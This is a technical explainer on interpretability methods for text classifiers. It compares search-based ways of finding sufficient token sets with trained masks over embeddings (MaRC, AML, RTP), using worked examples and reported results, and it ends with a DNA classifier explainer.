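Greedy removal hides the least important token, recalculates the importance of the rest, and repeats until any further removal would break the condition. For 250 tokens this takes up to 250 + 249 + … + 1 = 31,375 model runs, as many as checking every token and every pair of tokens. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) reduce the computation in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* by estimating all the importances from one gradient calculation per removal.

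Removing tokens one at a time can go wrong because each removal relies on importance scores that may change at the next step. Feng and colleagues shortened the question "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" one word at a time. "Advertisement" was the most important word at the second step and the least important at the third.

This can lead to a poor answer. Suppose a classifier reads the words "superb", "warm", "witty" and "wise", and we allow the probability of "positive" to fall by at most 0.10, from 0.95 to 0.85.

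| Words kept | Probability of "positive" (invented) |
|---|---|
| All four | 0.95 |
| "Warm", "witty" and "wise" | 0.94 |
| "Superb" and any two others | 0.92 |
| "Superb" and any one other | 0.91 |
| "Superb" alone | 0.90 |
| Any two of "warm", "witty" and "wise" | 0.70 |
| Any one of "warm", "witty" and "wise" | 0.60 |

Removing "superb" lowers the probability by 0.01 and removing any other word lowers it by 0.03, so greedy removal hides "superb" first. Removing any of the three remaining words would then drop the probability to 0.70, so the procedure stops there. The smallest sufficient set is "superb" alone, but greedy removal discarded it because the other three words together could make up for its absence.

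Instead starting from an empty text and greedily adding words would find "superb" at once. But this fails when a classifier needs both "not" and "good", because neither word changes the output by itself, so the first choice is a guess.

Beam search keeps several candidate sets at each step. With a width of two, it would keep the set without "superb" and also a set such as "superb", "witty" and "wise", which leads to the smallest sufficient set. Feng and colleagues used a width of five and found that larger widths gave comparable results. Beam search can still drop the candidates that lead to the smallest sufficient set if enough others score better early on.

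Beam search can also rank all the tokens, which is useful when a score averages over several cut-offs. A text of ten tokens has 3,628,800 possible rankings. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) shows that sufficiency and comprehensiveness, averaged this way, are sums with one term per cut-off. A beam search can therefore extend rankings one token at a time and keep those with the best partial sums.

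Local search fixes the number of tokens to keep. It starts from a random set, swaps a kept token for a hidden one, and accepts the swap if the score improves. In the example, a search for one word might start at "warm" and would move to "superb" once it tried that swap. Local search struggles to find "not" and "good" together, because if it starts from two unrelated words, no single swap brings in both. Running several searches from different starting points makes missing the pair less likely.

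### Search methods on a fixed budget

Hase and colleagues compared these ideas on BERT classifiers, using 500 texts from each dataset and hiding tokens by blocking attention to them. Each explanation could use 1,000 forward and backward passes in total. The scores are averages over sets that keep 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the tokens, and the search methods ran separately for each size. The table gives sufficiency in percentage points on three of the datasets, for classifiers trained in the usual way. In SNLI, the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another, while in BoolQ and MultiRC it answers questions about passages. MultiRC's passages are more than ten times as long as SNLI's inputs.

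| Method | SNLI | BoolQ | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 43.76 | 20.78 | 13.19 |
| LIME | 20.00 | 2.15 | −5.20 |
| Gradient search | 17.55 | 5.12 | −0.09 |
| Taylor search | 6.91 | 6.01 | 7.54 |
| Ordered search | −1.45 | 0.09 | −6.43 |
| Random search | −1.54 | −0.58 | −7.42 |
| Parallel local search | −1.65 | −1.17 | −10.17 |

A lower sufficiency score is better, and a negative score means that removing the other tokens raised the model's confidence. Taylor search is a beam search that uses gradients to predict which swap will help most. Ordered search uses a quarter of its budget to run LIME, then tries sets in the order given by LIME's scores. Parallel local search, which Hase and colleagues introduced, runs ten local searches of 100 steps each.

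Random search tries random sets of tokens and keeps the best one, yet only parallel local search beat it consistently. Random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, partly because the search methods optimise the same score that the comparison uses, while LIME doesn't. The result also suggests that sets which preserve the prediction are common, so a thousand random draws will usually include a good one. Sets whose removal destroys the prediction seem to be rarer. On comprehensiveness, LIME beat random search on three of the five main datasets with ordinary classifiers, and parallel local search beat random search by 17 points on BoolQ.

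Gradient search did worse than random search on both measures on all five of those datasets. It learns one number per token, which sets the token's chance of being kept, and draws a new mask for each update. Each update needs a forward and a backward pass, so the budget allowed fewer than 500 updates. The method also aimed to keep 5 per cent of the tokens, although the comparison scored sets of up to 50 per cent. The results are good evidence against this version of gradient search on this budget, but they are little evidence about soft masks that blend embeddings, which it doesn't use.

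Hase and colleagues compared parallel local search, the best method, with exhaustive search on 500 very short film-review sentences, typically of ten tokens or fewer. It matched exhaustive search on sufficiency and came within 0.01 points on comprehensiveness. But ten tokens have only 252 subsets of size five, and fewer of any other size, so 1,000 runs could cover nearly all of them. Random search did almost as well. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset with long texts, parallel local search was still improving when its search budget ran out, and the true optimum is unknown.

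The ranking also depends on how many sizes the user wants. When Hase and colleagues split the 1,000 runs across all four sizes, 250 for each, search methods beat LIME in 15 of 24 comparisons and lost eight. LIME can use the same set of scores for all four sizes.

### Learning the interactions first

The procedures above spend a run on every set they try. Another strategy uses the runs to learn a formula that predicts the classifier's output from the mask, and then searches the formula, which is much cheaper to evaluate. LIME's linear formula leaves out interactions. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, include them by writing the output as

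f(m) = Σ F(T) × (−1)^(number of tokens in T that m keeps)

where the sum runs over all sets of tokens T. For the classifier that needs only "superb" or "excellent", the coefficient F is 0.75 for the empty set, −0.25 for each word and −0.25 for the pair. For the classifier that needs both "not" and "good", it is 0.25 for the empty set, −0.25 for each word and +0.25 for the pair. Each pair's coefficient is a quarter of the interaction score given earlier.

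SPEX relies on nearly all of the 2ⁿ coefficients being close to zero. It chooses masks in a pattern that adds the coefficients up in groups. If a group contains only one large coefficient, SPEX can identify it by flipping certain tokens in the masks and recording whether the group's total changes sign. The sequence of signs shows which tokens belong to that coefficient's set, and an error-correcting code allows for some of the signs being wrong.

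In "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score single words give both "never" and "fails" positive scores, while SPEX credits the pair. SPEX handles inputs of about 1,000 words or sentences, and Kang and colleagues report that it reproduced model outputs up to 20 per cent better than single-word scores did. It needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 tokens, according to *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025).

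ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many. It runs the model on random masks, fits an ensemble of decision trees to the outputs, and reads the coefficients off the trees. This works because large interactions tend to contain smaller ones, a pattern that decision trees learn well. For example, if three words matter as a group, some of the pairs usually matter too. Butler and colleagues found that about 200 coefficients were enough to match the full formula. Choosing which r tokens to remove then becomes an integer program, a standard type of optimisation problem, which takes negligible time to solve compared with running the model.

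One could search the formula for a smallest sufficient set in the same way and use one more run to check the result. The check matters because the formula is fitted to random masks that hide about half the tokens, and a set that keeps only three of 250 tokens is far from any of them. Kang and colleagues also warn that SPEX can fail when many interactions matter at once.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method, ProxySHAP, has lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets. ProxySHAP calculates interactions from the trees faster, and it can use the same runs to correct for the trees' mistakes. However, the correction becomes noisy for large groups of tokens in long inputs, so the paper recommends the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features. The tests measure how accurately a method estimates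 interactions, and a method could do well on them without finding small sufficient sets. Evidence on SPEX itself is narrower because its developers tested it on only a handful of datasets, according to *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026).

### Is the smallest set the right target?

For the digit-counting model in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, exact search keeps a single digit, even though the model must count both of the digits it compares, such as 8 and 1. A plot of the first layer's outputs shows that this layer separates the two relevant digits from all the others, but it cannot count them because it handles each position separately. The counting must happen in the next layer, which processes the sequence in order and needs every 8 and every 1.

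In the sequence 8 1 8 3 8, the 8s outnumber the digit they are compared with by three to one. They still outnumber it, one to zero, if everything except a single 8 is hidden. The paper compared several attributions with the correct one, which gives equal credit to every relevant digit. The attribution from exact search differed from it by 0.27, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to about 0.69. Integrated gradients did no better, while the paper's own method, which replaces the search with trained gates, scored 0.00.

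The paper calls this problem hindsight bias. The search starts from the known answer and discards any digits that turn out to be unnecessary, even though the model had to process them to reach that answer.

One reply is that the single 8 still correctly shows what is enough, and is wrong only when a reader takes it to show what the model used. Knowing what is enough can be valuable. Feng and colleagues cut the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" down to "did", and a reading-comprehension model gave the same correct answer, with its confidence rising from 0.78 to 0.91. A developer can learn from this that the model barely needs the question.

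This reply is right, but whether a set is enough still depends on what replaces the hidden digits. If they can take any value, as in Barceló and colleagues' definition, a single 8 is no longer enough, because the other four digits could all be 1s. Two 8s are not enough either, because the other three could be 1s. The smallest set that guarantees the result is all three 8s, which is much closer to what the model counts, although it still leaves out the 1.

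The same requirement would be too strict for most reviews. If any words could fill the gaps, "funny" could become "not remotely funny", so the smallest sufficient set might be nearly the whole text.

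## How is a continuous mask over embeddings trained?

A text of n tokens has 2ⁿ possible hard masks, each of which keeps or removes every token. A soft mask relaxes these yes-or-no decisions into n continuous values, which gradient descent can adjust together. One can fit the values to a single text or train a network that outputs them for any text. Both approaches need a loss function that measures how good a mask is.

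Training a mask to explain a prediction comes from image classification. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) trained one mask per image to find either the smallest region whose removal destroys the prediction or the smallest region that preserves it. Unrestricted masks contained fine artificial patterns that changed the prediction without hiding the object, so Fong and Vedaldi penalised abrupt changes in the mask between neighbouring pixels.

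### A mask fitted to one text

The masking method of Brinner and Zarrieß, which blends embeddings with padding, is called MaRC, short for Mask-based Rationale Creation. Brinner and Zarrieß first published it in 2023. From a text x, a padding baseline b and a mask λ, it builds two inputs. The kept text x̃ is the blend given earlier, and the complement x̃ᶜ swaps the two weights:

complement: x̃ᶜ = (1 − λ)·x + λ·b

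A word that is three-quarters visible in the kept text is one-quarter visible in the complement. The frozen classifier reads both, and MaRC looks for the mask that minimises

loss = −log p(x̃) + log p(x̃ᶜ) + α₁ (mean of λ)² − α₂ (mean of log σ)

where p is the probability of the class to be explained. The weights are α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 1.2, and σ controls how far each word influences its neighbours.

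The first term favors masks whose kept text the classifier still assigns to the class, and the second favors masks whose complement the classifier does not assign to that class. In the invented review, the second term makes the mask keep "moving" as well as "funny".

The third term penalizes visible words. It squares the average mask value, so showing one more word adds more to the penalty when more of the text is already visible. The increase is nine times as large at an average of 0.9 as at 0.1.

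The choice of p affects which words count as evidence. A softmax probability rises only if the class's score rises relative to the other classes' scores. If a word raises the scores for "joy" and "love" equally, the probability of "joy" barely rises, and the mask tends to hide the word. Brinner and Zarrieß suggest passing the class's own score through a sigmoid instead, which would count that word as evidence for "joy", but they used the softmax version for text. With an image classifier, the softmax version highlighted only an animal's head and tail, the parts that distinguished its class from the others.

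### How neighbouring words share mask values

MaRC does not train λ directly. It trains two numbers for each word, a weight w and a width σ, and computes the mask from them:

λⱼ = sigmoid( Σᵢ wᵢ · exp(−d(i, j)² / σᵢ) )

Here d(i, j) is the number of positions between words i and j. Each word spreads its weight over its neighbours in a bell curve. At σ = 2, the next word receives 61 per cent of the weight, the second 14 per cent and the third 1 per cent. At σ = 8, the figures are 88, 61 and 32 per cent. All the pieces of a split word share one w and one σ.

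The last term of the loss falls as the widths grow, but more and more slowly. Doubling σ from 1 to 2 lowers it as much as doubling σ from 4 to 8. A width can stay small where a sharp edge lowers the other terms more than a larger width would lower this one. Fong and Vedaldi got smooth masks by enlarging and blurring a coarse one, which rules out sharp edges.

MaRC starts every w at 1.2 and every σ at 2. This gives λ ≈ 0.95 away from the ends of a text, so training starts with words almost fully visible and then hides some of them. Hiding a word requires a negative total, because a total of zero gives λ = 0.5.

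At each step, MaRC also adds a little random noise to both blended inputs and sets 5 per cent of the mask values to 0 or 1 at random. This makes it harder for the mask to depend on one exact blend that happens to produce the desired output. For texts over BERT's length limit, MaRC trains a separate mask for each overlapping segment and then merges the masks.

Brinner and Zarrieß chose these settings by judging how coherent the explanations looked on validation reviews, because those reviews had much sparser annotations than the test reviews. They therefore tuned the settings for plausibility rather than for faithfulness scores.

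### One gradient step

In an invented example, a classifier scores the text "funny film". Its log-odds for "positive" are 2 × λ, where λ is the mask value for "funny", and "film" has no effect. Both mask values start at 0.5, so the kept text and the complement are identical, and each has log-odds of 1 and a probability of 0.731.

The slope of the loss shows what a small increase in each mask value would do:

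| Term | Slope for "funny" | Slope for "film" |
|---|---|---|
| Kept text | −0.538 | 0 |
| Complement | −0.538 | 0 |
| Size penalty | +0.500 | +0.500 |
| Total | −0.576 | +0.500 |

The first entry is −(1 − 0.731) × 2. The complement contributes the same amount, because showing more of "funny" in the kept text hides more of it in the complement. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so "funny" becomes more visible and "film" becomes less visible.

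Suppose each word has an independent value, λ = sigmoid(w). The sigmoid's slope at λ = 0.5 is 0.25, so a step size of 1 moves the two w values from 0 to 0.144 and −0.125. If the words instead share weight with σ = 2, held fixed for this step, each w affects both words, and the opposite slopes partly cancel.

| | Before the step | After, independent values | After, shared values |
|---|---|---|---|
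| Mask value of "funny" | 0.500 | 0.536 | 0.511 |
| Mask value of "film" | 0.500 | 0.469 | 0.501 |
| Probability of "positive", kept text | 0.731 | 0.745 | 0.735 |
| Probability of "positive", complement | 0.731 | 0.717 | 0.727 |

With sharing, the mask value for "film" stays about the same, although the classifier ignores the word. This is how MaRC comes to highlight phrases, and it also means that a word may be highlighted because of the word beside it.

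In a real transformer, backpropagation gives the slope for a mask value. The slope is the dot product of the loss gradient at the blended embedding and xᵢ − bᵢ, the difference between the word's embedding and the padding embedding. With a fully open mask, a zero baseline and only the class score as the loss, the slope is input-times-gradient summed over the embedding's 768 numbers, apart from its sign. MaRC recalculates the slope at every step, so later slopes depend on which words earlier steps have dimmed.

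Even after the relaxation, gradient descent can settle on a mask that no small change improves, just as greedy removal got stuck with "warm", "witty" and "wise". Brinner and Zarrieß report that Adam, a form of gradient descent that carries momentum from earlier steps, was key to avoiding such masks.

### What goes wrong without each term

Brinner and Zarrieß removed parts of the method one at a time and used each version to explain a BERT classifier's decisions on film reviews that people had annotated. Word agreement and span agreement are F1 scores, which combine the share of highlighted text that annotators had marked with the share of marked text that the mask highlighted. A highlighted span matches a marked span if their overlap is more than half of the text they cover together.

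| Version | Word agreement | Span agreement | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MaRC | 0.473 | 0.163 | 0.028 | 0.518 |
| Without the size penalty | 0.349 | 0.046 | 0.120 | 0.266 |
| Without the complement score | 0.396 | 0.123 | 0.052 | 0.304 |
| Without the reward for wide σ | 0.447 | 0.091 | 0.036 | 0.535 |
| Without noise | 0.454 | 0.139 | 0.034 | 0.487 |

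Removing the size penalty hurt results most on every measure. A mask that keeps every word does well on both classifier scores, because the kept text is the original and the complement is only padding. Without the penalty, nothing lowers the mask values of unimportant words, so those values indicate little about how the words rank.

Removing the complement score reduced comprehensiveness by two-fifths, as expected, since the mask can then stop at the first sufficient set. Sufficiency also got worse, even though the objective still included the term that rewards it. The complement score may help to place the boundaries of the relevant passages, as Brinner and Zarrieß argue.

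The reward for wide σ mainly improves agreement with people. Without it, span agreement fell from 0.163 to 0.091, while comprehensiveness rose slightly. Removing scattered words can eliminate a prediction's support faster than removing whole phrases, so favoring phrases may reduce faithfulness somewhat. Brinner and Zarrieß conclude that every part is essential for the best performance, which holds for their agreement measures but not for comprehensiveness. The smaller differences are also somewhat uncertain because they don't report how much results vary across repeated runs.

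They did not test the method without the kept-text score. The loss would then reward only destroying the prediction in the complement while selecting as few words as possible. For "not good" in a negative review, hiding either word might be enough, and the loss would then not reward the mask for showing both. A similar test exists for a different method, which trains a network to produce the masks.

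### A network that predicts masks

MaRC trains a new mask from scratch for each text. An explainer instead learns one set of network weights from many texts, then uses them to produce a mask for a new text in one pass.

*Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) trained explainers of this kind for image classifiers, with a loss that also combines terms for the kept part of the image, the rest of the image, and the mask's size and smoothness. Each explainer was trained on 250,000 images and could then process more than a hundred a second. For text, *LLM Explainability via Attributive Masking Learning* (Barkan, Toib and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 1,000 training examples were enough. Its explainer starts from a pretrained language model, so it has far less to learn about its input. *What You Read is What You Classify* applies the same general design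 to a frozen DNA classifier.

Attributive Masking Learning, or AML, trains its explainer in five steps:

1. The frozen classifier reads a text and outputs its class probabilities.
2. The explainer reads the same text, with one extra vector at the end that encodes those probabilities, and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for every token.
3. AML blends each token's embedding with the [MASK] embedding according to its score. It makes a second copy with the scores reversed.
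4. The classifier reads both copies.
5. The loss sends gradients back through the classifier to the explainer. Only the explainer's weights change.

When the classifier is a BERT model, the explainer is another copy of pretrained BERT with a small network on top. This network has one hidden layer and maps a token's final vector to its score. The explainer uses the same network at every position, so it can handle texts of different lengths. The extra vector, which indicates the decision to explain, is an average of learned class embeddings weighted by the predicted probabilities.

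Training needs no annotated words. It does not need correct labels either, because the target is the classifier's own prediction, right or wrong.

### The three losses

Write y for the class probabilities on the full text, c for the top class and a for the explainer's scores over k tokens. The losses are:

- kept text: −Σⱼ yⱼ log pⱼ(x′), a cross-entropy that is lowest when the masked text reproduces the original probabilities
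- complement: −log(1 − p_c(x″)), which is low when the top class has lost its support
- size: −(1/k) Σⱼ log(1 − aⱼ), which rises steeply as a score approaches 1

AML uses a weighted sum of the losses. To see how the losses interact, return to the invented review with "funny" and "moving". Suppose the explainer scores its chosen tokens 0.9 and the others 0.05, and the classifier responds roughly as it did when whole tokens were hidden.

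| Loss | Only "funny" chosen | "Funny" and "moving" chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Kept text | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Complement | 2.53 | 0.24 |
| Size | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Total, equal weights | 3.15 | 1.17 |

The two masks score almost the same on the kept text alone, and the size loss is lower for the mask that keeps only "funny". The complement loss reverses the order, because the classifier still gives "positive" a probability of 0.92 when only "funny" is hidden.

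MaRC's complement term, log p, has a similar purpose but a different slope. With respect to the log-odds of the class, the slope is 1 − p for MaRC and p for AML. When the class probability for the complement is still 0.95, AML's slope is nineteen times MaRC's. At 0.05 the ratio is reversed, and MaRC keeps lowering a probability that is already negligible. MaRC's small slope at high probabilities matters less than it might seem, because its complement starts out as almost pure padding.

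Barkan and colleagues removed each of the classifier losses in turn for a DistilBERT model (a smaller version of BERT) that recognises emotions in text. The tuned version, described below, adjusts the explainer to each text.

| Version | Sufficiency, untuned | Comprehensiveness, untuned | Sufficiency, tuned | Comprehensiveness, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three losses | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
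| Without the kept-text loss | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Without the complement loss | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.67 |

Barkan and colleagues say that using both losses together is crucial, but these differences are small. In the untuned version, removing a loss even improved one of the two measures slightly. Removing the complement score from MaRC reduced comprehensiveness far more. Text length may explain the contrast, since most of the emotion texts are short and so contain less redundant evidence that a mask could leave out than a long film review does.

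### Tuning the explainer on one text

AML can also continue training the explainer on the single text being explained. This minimises the same loss, updating the explainer's weights for that text while keeping the class embeddings fixed. Unlike MaRC's search, this one starts from a mask that is already reasonable.

For a RoBERTa classifier, tuning made a large difference:

| Texts | Measure | Before tuning | After tuning |
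|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | Sufficiency | 0.236 | 0.006 |
| | Comprehensiveness | 0.235 | 0.576 |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | Sufficiency | 0.057 | −0.017 |
| | Comprehensiveness | 0.518 | 0.787 |

Part of this gain comes from selection. During tuning, AML records the chosen measure after each step and keeps the map that scores best on it for that text. Barkan and colleagues also searched for loss weights separately for each combination of dataset and measure. The sufficiency and comprehensiveness figures for the same texts can therefore come from two different explainers. A user who wants one heat map has to choose which measure to optimize, and that map may not reach both figures.

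### Explaining a large language model with a small explainer

The explainer can differ from the classifier in size and design. Barkan and colleagues used RoBERTa to explain Llama 2 and Mistral, two language models with about seven billion parameters each. For most tasks, they prompted the language model with a few solved examples and took the probabilities of the words that stand for the classes. The mask covers only the text to be classified, so the scores don't measure the effect of the instructions and examples.

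RoBERTa and Llama split text into tokens differently. If one RoBERTa token corresponds to several Llama tokens, each Llama token gets the RoBERTa token's score. If several RoBERTa tokens correspond to one Llama token, it gets the highest of their scores. Llama lacks a [MASK] token, so AML blends the token embeddings with the embedding for unknown words instead.

Training still requires backpropagating the loss through the large model. A user who can only send text to a commercial model and read its answers could run a trained explainer but not train one this way.

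### Does learning from many texts give better masks?

A mask fitted to one text can exploit quirks in how the classifier responds to that exact input. Dabkowski and Gal found that image masks fitted one at a time overfit badly and needed heavy smoothing, which left them blurry. They expected a shared network to overfit less in this way, because it has to produce masks for many images with the same weights.

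Brinner and Zarrieß (2024), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, ran MaRC on training texts and then trained a network, L2E-MaRC, to copy the resulting masks. L2E-MaRC received no other information about which words mattered. They compared the two methods on the same kind of frozen classifier, using film reviews and abstracts from invasion biology.

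| Texts | Method | Word ranking against annotators | Span agreement | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | MaRC | 0.428 | 0.181 | 0.036 | 0.478 |
| | Network that copies MaRC | 0.565 | 0.126 | −0.016 | 0.652 |
| Biology abstracts | MaRC | 0.366 | 0.219 | 0.040 | 0.459 |
| | Network that copies MaRC | 0.431 | 0.174 | 0.044 | 0.503 |

The copy beat the original on word ranking and comprehensiveness in both datasets. Brinner and Zarrieß attribute this to reduced overfitting. The accidental parts of MaRC's masks differ from text to text, so a network mostly learns the parts that recur. The copy did worse on span agreement, perhaps because it scores each word separately, with no built-in sharing between neighbours.

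This is good evidence that some of what MaRC highlights is accidental. However, the same averaging can also remove features that the classifier really uses. If a classifier reacts to a rare name that appears in one text out of ten thousand, the 1,000 texts used to train an explainer probably don't include that name. The explainer may then give the name a low score, while a mask fitted to that text can still find it. Such a miss would hardly change the average scores above, even though a developer looking for faults would care about it most.

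AML's tuning is a compromise because it starts from what many texts have in common and then adapts. The same measure is used to select the tuned mask and to score it, so the results do not show how much of the adaptation is real and how much is overfitting.

Explainers can also learn to ignore the requested class. When Dabkowski and Gal always requested the correct class during training, their network simply masked the most prominent object in the image. They solved this by requesting a false class 30 per cent of the time and applying only the size penalty in those cases, so that the correct output was an empty mask. AML gives its explainer the classifier's own predictions and never requests a false class, so the explainer gets little training on questions such as why a text was not "joy".

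### A classifier that outputs its own masks

The 2024 paper's main proposal, the rationalized transformer predictor (RTP), has no separate explainer. It is a single transformer with two kinds of output. The final vector at [CLS] gives the class probabilities, as in an ordinary BERT classifier. The final vectors at the other tokens give a w and a σ for every word and every class, and MaRC's formula turns these into one mask per class.

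A separate mask for each class is useful when a text can belong to several classes. A biology abstract may address two hypotheses in different sentences, and a single mask could not show which sentence supported which hypothesis.

Each training step runs the model twice. In the first pass, the model takes the unaltered text and outputs both probabilities and masks. An ordinary classification loss compares the probabilities with the correct labels. For each correct class, RTP then blends the text with padding to make a kept text and a complement, and feeds both back into the same model. The kept text should produce the correct labels. The complement should bring the class's probability below a small threshold, where the loss on the complement becomes zero. Two more loss terms keep the masks small and pull the widths σ towards 3.

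RTP uses the second pass only to evaluate the masks. Gradients flow back through it to the mask values and then to the weights that produced them, but RTP does not train the model to classify the blended texts better. Earlier models of this type usually trained the classifier on the selected words alone, and they classified less accurately than a standard model in Brinner and Zarrieß's comparisons. RTP classified about as well as the standard model, with F1 scores of 0.975 against 0.965 on film reviews and 0.777 against 0.776 on the abstracts. Brinner and Zarrieß attribute the small gains to variation between training runs.

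### Why RTP cannot explain an existing classifier

Suppose a company uses a BERT classifier to moderate posts, and a user asks why it removed one. An RTP trained on the same data might also remove the post, but its mask would describe the RTP's own decision rather than the classifier's. The classification loss and the mask losses change the same weights, so training produces a new model even if it starts from the same pretrained BERT.

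An explanation of one model can misrepresent another model with similar accuracy. Chen and Ji (2020), in *Learning Variational Word Masks to Improve the Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, give the example of two similar networks that both correctly label "An exceedingly clever piece of cinema" as positive. The same explanation methods highlighted "clever" for one network but not for the other.

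Chen and Ji's method, VMASK, trains the mask together with the classifier, which keeps using it after training. VMASK learns how likely each word in the vocabulary is to be useful for the task and multiplies the word's embedding by that probability before passing it to the classifier. "Good" has the same mask value in "good" and in "not good", so VMASK shows which words matter to the task overall, while RTP's masks depend on the sentence.

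This difference also affects comparisons of faithfulness. On film reviews, RTP scored 0.851 on comprehensiveness and MaRC scored 0.478, but the two scores come from different classifiers. RTP may find the relevant words more accurately, but training with masks may also have made its classifier more sensitive to missing words. Running MaRC on the trained RTP classifier would help separate these explanations, since both methods would then be scored on the same model.

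None of this is a problem for someone who has not yet chosen a classifier, since RTP produces an explanation with every decision, and that explanation is about the model that made the decision. Someone who must explain an existing model could keep the idea but freeze the classifier and train only a separate mask network, which would be a method similar to AML.

### What each approach costs

MaRC needs hundreds of forward passes and gradient calculations for each text, whereas a trained explainer does most of its computation in advance. Brinner and Zarrieß report that explaining one prediction of a BERT classifier takes two to three minutes, depending on text length, and consider this too slow for many real-time uses.

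| Method | Work before the first explanation | Work per explanation | Reported time per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | None | Hundreds of passes, forwards and backwards | 2 to 3 minutes |
| AML, untuned | Train an explainer on about 1,000 texts | One forward pass through the explainer | 0.01 seconds |
| AML, tuned | The same | About 4s + 1 passes for s tuning steps | 1.5 to 1.6 seconds |
| RTP | Train a new classifier | None beyond the classification itself | No notable overhead |

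The times come from different machines and texts, so the ratio between them is only approximate, but hardware alone could not plausibly explain a difference between minutes and hundredths of a second. AML's figures are for a RoBERTa model on sentences averaging 14 words and reviews averaging 226. Barkan and colleagues measured them on 50 sentences and 15 reviews.

In AML's formula, each tuning step takes four passes, one forward and one backward through each of the explainer and the classifier. Producing the mask adds one pass to the total. The formula treats the two masked copies as a single batch. At 0.01 seconds a pass, about 37 steps would take 1.5 seconds.

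Training time is harder to compare, because Barkan and colleagues report the size of the training set but not how long training took. To choose loss weights, they also train several explainers and select one, and they repeat this for each dataset and measure. RTP takes longer to train than an ordinary classifier because of the second pass and because the masks take more rounds of training to learn than the labels do.

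Training a network to imitate MaRC takes the longest to set up, because MaRC must first be run on the training texts. At two to three minutes per text, 1,600 film reviews would take between 53 and 80 hours on one machine.

Like AML, the image explainer in *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) is trained once for each classifier and then needs a single forward pass per image. It also allows a few extra gradient steps for inputs that need closer examination.

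MaRC can finish explaining a handful of disputed decisions before an explainer has been trained, but only a trained explainer or a model like RTP is fast enough for a classifier that labels thousands of posts an hour. An explainer trained on the classifier's old weights may not describe the new ones, so it needs retraining or at least rechecking after each update, while MaRC can run on the updated classifier straight away.

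## What did a learned mask show about a DNA classifier?

A trained explainer can work on DNA much as it does on text, because a DNA classifier also converts tokens into embeddings. Daniel Berman and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory tried this in *What You Read is What You Classify*, posted in February 2026 and published in the journal *AI* in May. The masks are harder to judge than highlights on a film review. Nobody can tell by looking at a stretch of DNA which letters should mark it as bacterial, so the evidence has to come from how the classifier responds to the masks.

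### The classifier and the explainer

The frozen classifier is a Nucleotide Transformer, a DNA model with 50 million parameters. Its input is a sequence of 1,500 letters, split into about 250 tokens of six letters each. For each sequence, it predicts the source's superkingdom (archaea, bacteria, eukaryotes or viruses), phylum (out of 55) and genus (out of 1,878).

Half of the 5.2 million sequences in the dataset come from eukaryotes and only 4 per cent from viruses. Berman and colleagues therefore report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each class. A classifier that always predicted "eukaryote" would score 25 per cent on this measure, compared with 50 per cent on ordinary accuracy. The actual classifier scores 99.05 per cent on superkingdom, 97.39 on phylum and 71.67 on genus.

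The explainer is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design that processes tokens in order and carries information from one to the next. It processes the sequence in both directions with two layers of 40 units, and its final layer gives every token a value between 0 and 1 for each class. Given these sizes, it has fewer than a million parameters. Unlike the explainer in Attributive Masking Learning, it produces masks from the sequence alone, without receiving the classifier's prediction. Berman and colleagues trained it on 239,391 sequences, around 5 per cent of the classifier's training data.

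### One mask per class

The method comes from image classification, where Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Classify*, trained an explainer that outputs a separate mask for each class a photo might contain. If a photo shows a cat on a sofa, training merges the "cat" and "sofa" masks into a target mask by taking the larger value at each pixel. It merges the masks of all the absent classes into a non-target mask in the same way. The frozen classifier receives the photo twice, once multiplied by the target mask and once by that mask's complement.

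A DNA sequence has only one correct class at each rank. At the genus rank, the target mask is therefore the mask of the correct genus, and the non-target mask is the maximum over the masks of the other 1,877 genera.

Berman and colleagues multiply the token embeddings, rather than pixels, by the mask. This is the blending formula from earlier with a zero vector as the baseline.

### The four losses

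The explainer minimises the sum of four losses, all with a weight of 1. Write C for the number of classes, p for the classifier's probabilities on the masked sequence and q for its probabilities on the complement:

- classification: −(1/C) × [log p(correct class) + Σ log(1 − p(c)) over the other classes]
- entropy of the complement: (1/C) × Σ q(c) log q(c) over all classes
- area: the mean of the target mask, plus the mean of the non-target mask, plus a penalty if the target mask is too small or too large
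- total variation: the average absolute difference between neighbouring mask values, for both masks

The classification loss is low when the classifier predicts the correct label from the kept tokens. The entropy loss is lowest when the classifier gives every class the same probability on the complement. With four superkingdoms, it is −0.35 if each class gets 25 per cent and 0 if one class gets 100 per cent. The complement loss in Attributive Masking Learning is low whenever the original class loses its support, even if another class gains it. Suppose hiding part of a viral sequence makes the classifier give "bacterium" a probability of 97 per cent. The complement loss would be low, but the entropy loss would be about −0.04, close to the 0 it would be if "virus" still had 100 per cent.

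The user sets a minimum share a and a maximum share b for the area penalty. Berman and colleagues do not give values for a and b, so the table uses a = 0.1 and b = 0.5 with a hard target mask.

| Share of tokens kept | Mean of the mask | Penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
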